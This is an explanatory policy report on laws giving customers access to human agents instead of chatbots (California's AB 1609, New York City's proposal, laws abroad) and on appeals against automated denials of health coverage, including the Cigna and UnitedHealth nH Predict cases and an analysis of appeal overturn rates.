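Some companies have found that automating customer service has limits. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and reported 25% fewer repeat inquiries. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting people so that customers could always reach one. Klarna kept the assistant for routine inquiries.

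In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 call centre jobs. The bank said a new voice bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, but the Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank admitted that it had assessed the roles wrongly, apologized and let the staff stay.

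Both cases suggest that companies can overestimate how much work a bot has taken over, but neither company published results by type of complaint. Opponents of regulation could cite the same cases to argue that the market corrects bad service without a law. Market pressure works best where customers can easily leave, but a customer who has already paid can only threaten to make her next purchase elsewhere.

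### What California's AB 1609 requires

California's AB 1609, which Zbur wrote and the governor signed on September 28, 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally and protects customers whose account address is in California. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers services only if customers pay for them and excludes those with a free option and a paid upgrade, so it does not help a user locked out of a free social media account. It helps the coat customer if she bought from a large chain but not from a small online shop.

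A covered company may not present its chatbot as human. It must offer a simple way to request an agent on every customer service channel, and a commonly understood command, menu choice or spoken request is enough. The duty applies during regular business hours, which include ten hours a day, five days a week, or eight hours a day, seven days a week.

Once the customer asks, the company must make a good-faith effort either to connect her to an agent within 15 minutes or to give her a specific appointment within one business day, whichever it chooses. Pharmacies may also choose to return the call within one business hour, which would have spared Zbur most of his wait.

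After the first connection, the company must also make a good-faith effort under the act to keep any single hold to 15 minutes and the total to an hour. If that hour starts only when an agent first answers, as the wording suggests, the coat customer could wait 15 minutes for an agent and then another hour as she moves between departments, and the company would still meet its targets.

A company meets the good-faith standard if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed and intended to achieve compliance. A company that staffs its lines sensibly but misses the deadline for reaching an agent one afternoon has probably not broken the law. The act also excuses failures caused by emergencies, outages and other events outside the company's control. The deadline doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail.

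Only public prosecutors can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Customers can't sue under it directly, but National Law Review notes that they may try to base a claim on a violation under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices.

The act exempts hospitals when they communicate about health care, which includes appointment scheduling, referrals, billing, insurance and prior authorization. A patient disputing a bill with a hospital's bot therefore has no right under the act to a human agent. Health insurers have no equivalent exemption, so a large insurer would have to connect a customer who calls about a denied claim to an agent, although the agent wouldn't need the power to reverse the denial. The act also exempts credit reporting agencies, as well as telecommunications and water services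 that comply with the state's service rules.

### How the bill became weaker

Zbur's original proposal was much stricter. His office's announcement, *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act* (2026), promised a live representative within five minutes, by chat or phone. The digests of successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) and the committees' analyses show how much the legislature weakened the proposal.

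| | Version of March 2026 | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach an agent | 5 minutes | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Total time on hold | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| Standard | Must meet the limits | Good-faith effort |
| Telephone service | Some online companies must offer it | Companies without it needn't add it |
| Complaint process for customers who can't reach an agent | Required | Not required |
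| Penalty | Up to $10,000, for a pattern of violations | Up to $5,000, then $10,000 for each later violation |

Only the penalty rule became stricter in an important respect, because prosecutors no longer have to prove a pattern. Other changes made smaller concessions to companies. In the April version, the customer, not the company, chose between an early connection and an appointment, and could also choose to communicate by phone, email or text. The June version exempted companies that had no phone service on January 1, 2026 from having to add one. The final text moved that date to January 1, 2027, so a company could still close its phone line after the governor signed the bill and qualify for the exemption, provided that customers can promptly reach an agent some other way.

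### Arguments over AB 1609

District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, a union that represents many customer service workers, sponsored the bill. The union argued that bots trap customers in repetitive exchanges and that being unable to reach a service may harm people's health or employment. It also argued that unregulated automation would displace workers. Only the argument about jobs supports human agents where a bot would do equally well. The act is consistent with both arguments because it doesn't make the customer prove that the bot has failed.

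The California Chamber of Commerce, leading a coalition of business groups, asked for such a condition in *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a June letter to legislators. It wanted the duty to begin only if the chatbot couldn't address the customer's concerns. But someone has to decide when the chatbot has failed. If the company decides, the customer with the missing coat may be stuck with the bot again, because the shop considers her question answered.

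The coalition's objection to rigid deadlines is more persuasive. A utility has to take a call about a gas leak before one about a bill, and agents under time pressure may rush and make mistakes. Companies might also have to staff for peak demand all day. Appointments address much of this objection by letting companies move routine calls to the next day. But they don't stop agents from hurrying customers off the line, because the act measures only how quickly agents answer, not the quality of their help.

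CalChamber also defended digital channels, arguing that a company can often verify a customer's identity more safely through uploaded documents than over the phone. InternetWorks, an association of online companies, told the Senate committee that offering a chatbot to even a few users could trigger costly duties toward all of them, so companies would offer help pages and forums instead. This objection is now much weaker because the enacted definition covers large businesses whether or not they use a chatbot.

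The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, opposed the five-minute version in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026). It argued that companies use chatbots largely because demand fluctuates, and that the bill would force them to hire more agents instead. It also pointed out that the bill didn't require companies to record response times, so the attorney general would have to prove violations from customers' complaints alone. The legislature relaxed the deadlines but didn't add a recording requirement. It also removed the complaint process, which would have been one of prosecutors' few sources of evidence.

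The Reason Foundation proposed an alternative standard based on whether customers get their problems resolved, by a human or a machine. This is closer to what customers want and would leave companies free to improve their bots. But it would be much harder to check than a limit on waiting time, which is a cruder standard, because it would need a neutral way to judge whether a complaint has been resolved. Business groups dislike that too. When New York City proposed a rule with a similar element, Steven Fulop, head of the business group Partnership for New York City, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had really solved a problem.

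### New York City's proposal

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule on automated customer service on October 20, 2026. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reported that the rule would apply to any company doing business in the city, including those based elsewhere. The city's announcement mentioned no revenue threshold. The rule would cover telephone menus and simple bots as well as AI, as long as technology handles all or substantially all of the communication.

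According to Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los "bucles sin salida"* (2026), a New York proposal would require companies to tell customers at the start that they are dealing with an automated system. Customers would also have to be able to reach a person in a single step, without going through more menus or giving a reason. If no agent is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the company could instead explain how to get human help another way, such as through a form or a message with a stated response time. A company that offered neither a person nor an alternative would be presumed to have committed a deceptive and unconscionable trade practice, unless it could show otherwise.

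The proposal would also prohibit companies from advertising customer service while "repeatedly and unreasonably" sending people to irrelevant menus or giving them unresponsive or erroneous information, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). This could help the coat customer even if she never reached an agent, as long as the bot's reply was wrong and not just unwelcome. Companies couldn't escape responsibility by blaming the technology, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot in a Canadian case.

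The rule would also require records that California's doesn't. Companies would have to keep logs of every covered interaction for three years, along with annual totals and evidence of how they offered access to a person, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). These records would make violations easier to prove, but keeping them would be a considerable burden for a small shop with a basic chatbot. The fines are $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for later ones, and customers could also receive restitution.

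The rule may not cover some of the companies that New Yorkers complain about. Infobae, citing Bloomberg Law, reported that it wouldn't apply to airlines and national banks, which are under federal jurisdiction. National Law Review treats whether it would apply to banks as an open question. The rule was still a proposal in late November. Sundaram gave November 19 as the date of the public hearing, while Legal 500 gave December 18 for both the hearing and the end of the comment period.

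### Food delivery and laws abroad

A narrower California law, AB 578, gives customers of food delivery platforms a right to refunds as well as access to a person. It became law on October 6, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB578* (2025), and has applied since January 2026. Platforms must let a customer reach a person if the automated system can't deal with the problem, which is close to the condition that the Chamber wanted in AB 1609. They must also refund the customer in full if the order never arrives or is the wrong one. Because of this right to a refund, a customer whose dinner never arrived would depend much less on the agent's discretion than the customer with the missing coat.

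Spain's customer service law of December 2025 sets deadlines for both answering calls and resolving complaints. It gave companies a year to adapt, so its main duties begin to apply at the end of December 2026. It covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy and telecommunications. They may not rely only on automated answering systems, must on average answer 95% of calls within three minutes, and have 15 working days to resolve most complaints. Customers therefore know when to expect a decision, although a company can also meet the deadline by rejecting the complaint.

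A 2008 Brazilian decree required companies in federally regulated sectors, such as banking, airlines and telecommunications, to offer telephone service around the clock and an option to speak to an agent in the first menu. Its 2022 replacement lets companies use other channels for round-the-clock service but requires them to have people answer the phone for at least eight hours a day. It still sets a deadline for answering complaints, which is seven days.

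In October 2025 the Netherlands' consumer authority and its data protection authority issued a joint statement that customers must always be able to reach a person, and that chatbots must be recognizable and must not give incorrect or evasive answers. The statement is not a new law. The regulators urged the European Commission to include clear rules on this in the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU law on manipulative design and other unfair online practices. The Commission scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the Council would then have to agree on a text, so the plan gives customers no rights yet.

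### Why access to a person is weaker than a review

AB 1609 defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides service or support for the company. The definition doesn't require training, access to evidence or the power to change a decision. In June, CalChamber asked whether any live representative would satisfy the 15-minute requirement or only one capable of resolving the issue. The legislature didn't clarify this, and on the plain wording any live representative would satisfy the requirement.

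A right to review sets requirements for what happens after the customer reaches a person. The reviewer of the coat refund would have to look at the courier's photograph and location data, consider the customer's account of where she was that day, and be able to order the payment. Colorado requires roughly this of reviewers in the areas its act covers. Witnesses at the October hearing disagreed about whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether it changes the outcome, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026).

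Unlike a review, access to a person doesn't require the customer to show that software made a significant decision about her, or any decision at all, so it also helps people who are confused or whose problem doesn't fit the menu. It is also quick, and it suits sums too small to justify a formal review. Legislators could make it much more useful by requiring companies to let agents settle claims up to a modest amount, or to give written reasons when an agent upholds the bot's refusal.

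AB 1609 includes neither requirement. From January, the coat customer could reach an agent in 12 minutes, only for the agent to repeat the bot's refusal within another two minutes. She might still have to dispute the charge with her card issuer.

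## Appeals against automated denials of health coverage

American patients have much stronger rights against health insurers than AB 1609 gives the customer with the missing coat. When an insurer refuses to cover treatment, the patient can appeal to someone with the power to reverse the decision and, if that fails, to a reviewer outside the company. Many insurers also have to publish how often appeals succeed, which makes this the best-measured system of appeals to a human. The figures are easy to misread because they cover only the denials that patients appeal. In Medicare Advantage, insurers reverse most of those, but patients appeal only about one in nine denials.

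### From the request to an outside reviewer

Suppose an 80-year-old woman with a Medicare Advantage plan is in hospital with a broken hip. Her doctors want to send her to a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. The hospital sends her insurer a prior authorization request with her diagnosis and notes from her doctors and therapists.

Software often handles the request first. It can check whether the service needs authorization, whether documents are missing and whether the case meets the insurer's criteria. It may then approve the request without anyone reading the file. In *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), the health policy research group KFF found that large insurers took a median of about one day to decide a standard request in 2025, and attributed the speed partly to such technology.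 A request that the software doesn't approve typically goes to a nurse or therapist. If that person can't approve it, a physician decides.

If the physician refuses, the insurer sends a notice explaining its reasons and how to appeal. The first appeal goes to the insurer, where a physician who took no part in the original decision must reconsider it. If the insurer upholds its denial, the next step is an outside review. Medicare Advantage insurers must forward the case to an independent reviewer, but patients in the Marketplace plans that people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act have to request the review.

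| Step | Medicare Advantage | Marketplace plans |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's first decision | 7 days | 15 days |
| Patient's time to appeal | 65 days from the date of the notice | 180 days |
| Insurer's decision on the appeal | 30 days | 30 days |
| Start of outside review | Automatic | Patient must ask within four months |
| Outside reviewer's decision | 30 days | 45 days |

These limits apply to standard requests made before treatment, and are of little use to someone already in the hospital. In urgent cases, each decision is due within 72 hours. A Medicare Advantage patient who loses the outside review can appeal to an administrative law judge if about $200 or more is at stake, then to an appeals council and finally to a federal court. Medicaid managed care, the privately run part of the public insurance for people with low incomes, also starts with an appeal to the insurer, but a patient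 who loses has to request a state hearing.

The appeal works differently if the insurer approves the woman's stay and later decides to stop paying for it. The facility must give her notice at least two days before coverage ends. To get a fast decision, she must appeal by noon on the day before coverage ends, and her appeal goes directly to an outside organization that Medicare pays. She receives a detailed explanation of the decision only if she appeals, so she must decide whether to appeal without knowing the insurer's full reasons. If she stays and loses the appeal, she may have to pay for the extra days herself.

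### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Before a Medicare Advantage insurer denies care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another suitable health professional with expertise in the relevant field must review the case. Under a 2023 rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, insurers must also follow the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare, the program that the government runs itself, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). They must consider the patient's medical history, clinical notes and the treating doctor's recommendation. In February 2024 CMS explained that, under these requirements, an insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone.

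This arrangement requires human sign-off only for denials. Software may still approve a request by itself, so the insurer needs a physician only for the minority of cases in which a mistake could deprive someone of care.

Several states have written similar rules for the insurers they regulate. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another competent professional to determine that care isn't medically necessary. Any AI tool the insurer uses must take account of the patient's own history and circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. Nebraska prohibits insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a denial. Texas goes further and prohibits them from using automated systems to make a denial, even in part. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent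 medical judgment.

The differences in wording matter when a doctor approves whatever the software proposes. An insurer could argue that this satisfies Nebraska's rule, because a person was also involved. It would have more trouble in Arizona, where the law describes what the doctor has to do. But none of these four states sets a minimum time for the review, and to prove that a doctor didn't exercise judgment, an investigator needs the company's internal records.

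These state laws also cover fewer patients than their wording suggests. Federal law largely keeps states from regulating the coverage decisions of Medicare Advantage plans or of self-funded plans, in which employers pay their workers' medical costs directly. Self-funded plans cover most workers who have insurance through a job, and KFF notes that those run by private employers publish no prior authorization data.

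The federal government is extending automated review to traditional Medicare through a pilot called WISeR, which began in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington on January 1, 2026. Technology companies use AI and other tools to screen requests for selected services, including skin substitutes for chronic wounds and electrical nerve stimulators. CMS says that licensed clinicians must make any decision against payment. But it pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to employ clinicians who rarely disagree with the software. There are some checks on this incentive, since CMS also adjusts the payments for quality and providers can resubmit refused requests.

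### Cigna's batch denials

The best-known evidence that a doctor's sign-off can be a formality comes from Cigna, one of the largest American insurers. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, which compares the procedure on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and marks the claim for denial if Cigna's rules don't accept that procedure for that diagnosis. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to company records, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

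Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple software for matching codes, involved no AI and covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. The reviews took place after treatment, so according to Cigna they didn't deny anyone care. The company also said that most claims that went through the system were paid automatically.

The reply does distinguish PxDx from prior authorization, since a PxDx denial can't deprive a patient of a test she has already had, though she may still have to pay for it. Whether the software counts as AI doesn't matter to her. If Cigna's list settled the outcome and the doctor signed the denial without looking at her file, the software made the decision. ProPublica also reported that when Cigna considered adding one nerve test to the list, it expected only 5% of patients to appeal. An insurer that expects so few appeals has little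 financial reason to prevent errors in small claims.

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023, alleging that doctors denied about one claim a second, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. In 2025 the court let part of the suit go ahead. On October 30, 2026, the plaintiffs asked it to approve a class of 3 million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). The court has not yet decided whether Cigna's reviews were lawful.

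### The nH Predict lawsuit

A case against UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, concerns its software nH Predict, which compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how long she will need to stay in a facility. The two sides dispute whether physicians are free to disagree with the estimate.

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. His estate is the lead plaintiff in *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, filed in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023. The defendants include naviHealth, the subsidiary that runs nH Predict. UnitedHealth renamed the subsidiary Home & Community Care in 2024, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents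 in AI coverage denial case*, from the trade publication Becker’s.

The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict is the main factor in how much care a patient gets. In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), in which both sides summarized their cases, the plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth forces its nurses and physicians to follow the software's result exactly. Internal naviHealth documents described by HEALTH CARE un-covered set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

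UnitedHealth denies that the software decides anything. In its most detailed reply, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators, who are licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve coverage but not deny it. If they can't establish that care is necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, physicians who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict. The company says the software helps staff and families prepare for discharge, for instance by arranging home care. In a statement quoted in the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, the company called the allegations unfounded.

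Even by UnitedHealth's account, coordinators use the prediction to help set the dates on which they review whether a stay is still necessary, although the company says they rely on their own clinical judgment for the final schedule. An early predicted discharge can therefore bring an early review. A coordinator under pressure to meet a 1% target could also refer more cases to the physicians, without ever denying one herself. The physician might then decide independently or defer to the way the coordinator presented the case. The company hasn't said how many denials its 122 physicians issue or how long they spend on each, so its staff numbers don't show which is more common.

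In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota held that federal Medicare law displaced most of the claims against UnitedHealth. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived because the company's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The court hasn't settled who made them, which would be the question at trial. The plaintiffs could therefore win without showing that any denial was medically wrong.

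In its ruling, the court also waived the usual requirement that patients finish their appeals before suing over Medicare benefits, on the ground that further appeals would have been futile. UnitedHealth still raises unfinished appeals as a defense in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). It admits there that someone filed appeals for Lokken and that his plan didn't cover his care after the denial, but it denies most of the other allegations.

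In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents that could show how the nH Predict software worked in practice. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) covers the software's purpose, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians, the savings UnitedHealth expected, and the performance evaluations of the staff who used it. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. The judge explicitly left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

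The order cites a 2024 Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This suggests that the software contributed to the increase, but naviHealth took over the reviews at the same time. New staff, training and targets could have raised the denial rate even if nobody had followed the software's predictions.

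The plaintiffs' case has not yet gone to trial, and the court hasn't certified a class. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to request certification and says the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

The complaint alleges that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The first figure is the source of the most widely repeated claim about the case, that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. If both figures are right, the reversals amount to about 0.2% of all denials, and the 90% figure is very weak evidence of how many of the other 99.8% were wrong.

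### How often appeals succeed

Data from all Medicare Advantage insurers show the same pattern with far more appeals. KFF counted 52.8 million prior authorization decisions in 2024, of which insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million (7.7%). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials (about 470,000), and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials (about 380,000).

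High overturn rates predate the current generation of AI. The American Hospital Association's news service reported a federal finding that Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 75% of their own appealed denials between 2014 and 2016 (AHA, 2018). Algorithms may have produced some of the mistaken denials in 2024, but the overturn rate alone isn't evidence that they did.

In 2025, insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federally run Marketplace. KFF collected these figures from insurers' websites, where a 2024 regulation requires many insurers to publish them. They measure something different from the earlier figures, so the difference between the two sets is not evidence that Medicare Advantage insurers became much stricter on appeal within a year.

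The 2024 data cover nearly all insurers, include urgent requests, and count the insurer's own decision on the appeal. The 2025 figures cover only standard requests to the largest insurers, which had 69% of Medicare Advantage enrollment. For the 2025 figures, CMS told insurers to combine all levels of appeal, including outside review, though it seems to have added this instruction only in early 2026, shortly before the figures were due.

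KFF's method of averaging the 2025 figures probably matters too. Insurers didn't have to publish the number of appeals, so KFF weighted each company's percentage by its enrollment. If one insurer granted 90% of 9,000 appeals and another of equal size granted 40% of 1,000, together they would have granted 85% of appeals, but the average weighted by enrollment would be only 65%. Kaiser Permanente may have lowered the 2025 average in this way. It overturned 40% of appealed denials that year, and in 2024 its patients had appealed only 1.6% of denials, so its low rate would have affected an average weighted by enrollment much more than one based on the number of appeals.

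The differences between the three markets in 2025 may partly reflect their appeal rules. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services has suggested that automatic outside review encourages Medicare Advantage insurers to consider the first appeal more carefully. Insurers in the other two markets know that a patient who loses may give up. Traditional Medicare overturned an even smaller share of appealed prior authorization denials, 28.7% in 2022, though it required authorization for only a few kinds of service.

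### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The 80.7% covers only appealed denials, which are probably not typical of all denials because patients and doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. The figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of all denials that were wrong.

Suppose for the moment that every appeal in 2024 was decided correctly. The reversals then account for 0.115 × 0.807, or about 9.3%, of all denials. Another 2.2% were appealed and upheld. The remaining 88.5% were never tested. If *u* is the unknown share of these that were wrong, then

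share of all denials that were wrong = 0.093 + 0.885*u*

The share of denials that were wrong could range from 9.3%, if every untested denial was right (*u* = 0), to 97.8%, if every untested denial was wrong. Neither extreme is likely, but we can't determine the true share from the overturn rate. It would be about 18% if 10% of the untested denials were wrong, and about 54% if half were.

The assumption that appeals are decided correctly is also doubtful. An insurer may reverse a denial that was reasonable when it was made. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents needed to justify the service. If the hospital forgot to send the therapist's notes on the woman with the broken hip, a careful physician might refuse the request and a second physician, with the notes, might approve it. The appeal would have worked for her, but a better algorithm or a more independent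 physician wouldn't have prevented the denial, because the fault was in the paperwork. The patient's condition can also change between the denial and the appeal decision.

Insurers may have strategic reasons to grant appeals. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial and the outside reviewer disagrees, this hurts the plan's star rating, the public quality score that Medicare assigns. As KFF explains in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), an insurer that expects few appeals might rather grant them than risk this. It could deny care that it has little intention of refusing if someone appeals. A high overturn rate is consistent with this strategy, but honest second reviews would also produce one if hospitals often sent incomplete requests.

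Estimating the true error rate requires a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed. For a 2022 report, the inspector general's reviewers examined such a sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. They found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2019, patients appealed 7.5% of denials, and insurers overturned more than 80% of those they appealed. The overturn rate was about six times the error rate estimated from the sample.

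But if 13% of denials were also wrong in 2024, insurers wrongly denied more than 500,000 requests that year, compared with the 380,000 denials they reversed. Some of those reversals will have been for missing paperwork. The sample is small and old, though, and it predates UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict, which began in July 2019, so it can't show whether the software made denials more or less accurate.

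### What the inspector general found in 2026

Two inspector general reports from June 2026 are the first to break down the figures by type of care in this detail. They cover three kinds of facility that take patients after a hospital stay: skilled nursing facilities; inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which provide intensive therapy, for example after a stroke; and long-term care hospitals, which treat people with several serious conditions. The data come from 19 companies that had 29.3 million members in June 2024, about 86% of Medicare Advantage enrollment, according to PALTmed (2026), a professional association for long-term care medicine.

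The last row of the table applies the calculation above to each kind of facility.

| | Long-term care hospitals | Inpatient rehabilitation | Skilled nursing facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 65% | 54% | 12% |
| Denials appealed | 36% | 31% | 18% |
| Appealed denials overturned | 36% | 43% | 95% |
| Possible share of wrong denials | 13% to 77% | 13% to 82% | 17% to 99% |

Denials for skilled nursing may not have been worse than the others, despite their much higher overturn rate, because the possible ranges overlap almost entirely. The ranges for the other two facilities are narrower mainly because patients appealed more of those denials.

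*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026) concludes more cautiously from the 95% reversal rate that some patients were initially denied care they needed and that the denials nobody appealed are a cause for concern. That seems right, because an insurer that reverses so many appealed denials has a problem with its first reviews, whether from bad judgment or a poor way of collecting documents. The Medicare rule requiring a professional to review denials was in force at the time and evidently didn't prevent the problem.

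The contractor naviHealth handled half of all skilled nursing requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that did their own reviews and 9% for other contractors. Insurers overturned 97% of its denials on appeal. The 97% figure concerns admissions, although HEALTH CARE un-covered cites it as a reason to suspect the algorithm. UnitedHealth says that naviHealth's coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization in May 2023, more than a year before the inspector general's data. It also says that naviHealth doesn't use the software for rehabilitation facilities or long-term care hospitals, and the magistrate judge accepted this on the evidence before her. If UnitedHealth is right, the inspector general's figures don't measure how well nH Predict performs, but they do raise doubts about naviHealth's reviews without it.

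Differences between insurers are hard to explain by patients' needs alone. Among the three largest, CVS Health denied 80% of requests for long-term care hospitals, Humana 72% and UnitedHealth 71%, compared with 42% at other companies (MedCity News, 2026). For rehabilitation, UnitedHealth denied 66% of requests, Humana 54% and CVS 51%, compared with 41% at other companies. In *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, HHS OIG found that the share of rehabilitation denials overturned on appeal ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. Some plans may have sicker members, but such a wide range suggests that companies apply different standards to requests or to appeals.

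Insurers dispute that they deny too much. Their trade association, AHIP, said that the inspector general had ignored research on spending and quality problems in care after hospital stays, as well as missing documents and other administrative reasons for denials. CVS told Becker's, in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, that it reviews requests promptly and offers a clear appeals process. Cost is a legitimate concern, since traditional Medicare paid an average of $43,000 per stay in a long-term care hospital in 2023 and $16,000 in a skilled nursing facility, and the cheaper facility may suit some patients equally well. AHIP's point about missing documents explains why an insurer might reverse a denial without having misjudged the request, but it doesn't show how often this happened. Insurers have the files needed to show that.

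A successful appeal does not undo the delay caused by the initial denial, which averaged five to six days. For the woman with the broken hip, that could mean most of a week in a hospital bed with less therapy than she needs, and her plan may charge her for each day.

### Who does not appeal

Patients appealed denials for long-term care hospitals at twice the rate of denials for skilled nursing facilities. One plausible reason is that a long-term care hospital loses far more when an insurer refuses a $43,000 stay, so its staff have more reason to write the appeal. Patients whose doctor or hospital doesn't help have to write the appeal themselves, often while ill, and many people don't know that they can. In a 2023 KFF survey, only about four in ten insured adults thought they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

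Some people never appeal because they find another way to get care. They pay for it themselves, accept a cheaper facility or have the doctor submit a new request, which doesn't count as an appeal. Others go home without the care and either recover or get worse. In 2024, the share of denials that patients appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS, but CVS members were probably not twelve times as likely to have good grounds for appeal. Kaiser mostly runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors and insurance staff may settle more disagreements before a formal denial. Software that writes appeals could raise appeal rates.

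Insurers and their contractors denied 40% of nursing home residents' requests for skilled nursing care, compared with 11% for everyone else. The difference may have a medical explanation, since residents already receive some care where they live and an insurer could think more therapy wouldn't help them. But many residents are frail or have dementia and depend on a relative or the home's staff to object. If few of them appeal, unjustified denials could continue for years without affecting the overturn rate.

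The inspector general recommended that CMS regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor involved, and investigate the differences in denial rates. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations. Its next update on the recommendations about rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals was due on December 7, 2026. CMS is already running a pilot to collect more detailed figures from Medicare Advantage insurers, and it expects to make this reporting compulsory in 2027. Such data could show which contractors deny requests most often and which have patients who rarely appeal. To find out how many unappealed denials were wrong, CMS would still need clinicians to read a random sample of the files, as the inspector general did with files from 2019.

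## How often automated diagnosis is wrong

A patient wrongly told that a condition is harmless has little reason to appeal, unlike a patient refused coverage. How often diagnostic software makes this mistake depends on the software, the patients and how they use it. The best AI systems now diagnose written case histories more accurately than individual doctors. But when researchers gave chatbots from 2024 to members of the public, the users identified illnesses less often than people who relied on a search engine or their own knowledge.

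### How researchers measure mistakes

Sensitivity and specificity suit software that sorts cases into two groups, such as an app that classes moles as suspicious or harmless. The software usually calculates a score, and the developer chooses the score above which the app raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also flags more harmless moles, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Freeman and colleagues reviewed studies of skin-checking apps for the BMJ in 2020 and estimated that SkinVision, one of the best known, had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78%. An app with those rates would tell one in five users with a cancerous or precancerous mole that it was harmless. The estimate came from a small number of moles, and the technology has improved since.

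Software that names a disease has hundreds of possible answers, so researchers usually report top-diagnosis accuracy, the share of cases in which its first choice is correct. Mistaking one harmless virus for another lowers this score as much as mistaking a heart attack for indigestion. The score also ignores the rest of the list of possible diseases, which doctors call the differential diagnosis. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that Arya Rao and colleagues at Harvard Medical School found language models much better at the final diagnosis than at producing this list. A patient deciding whether to seek a second opinion needs the list to know which dangerous possibilities remain.

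Triage software assigns each case a level of urgency. It can advise too little care (under-triage), such as telling someone with a heart attack to see a doctor next week, or too much (over-triage), such as sending someone with a cold to the emergency department. Two tools that are each right 60% of the time can differ greatly in safety if one mostly over-triages and the other mostly under-triages.

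### What happens to 1,000 users

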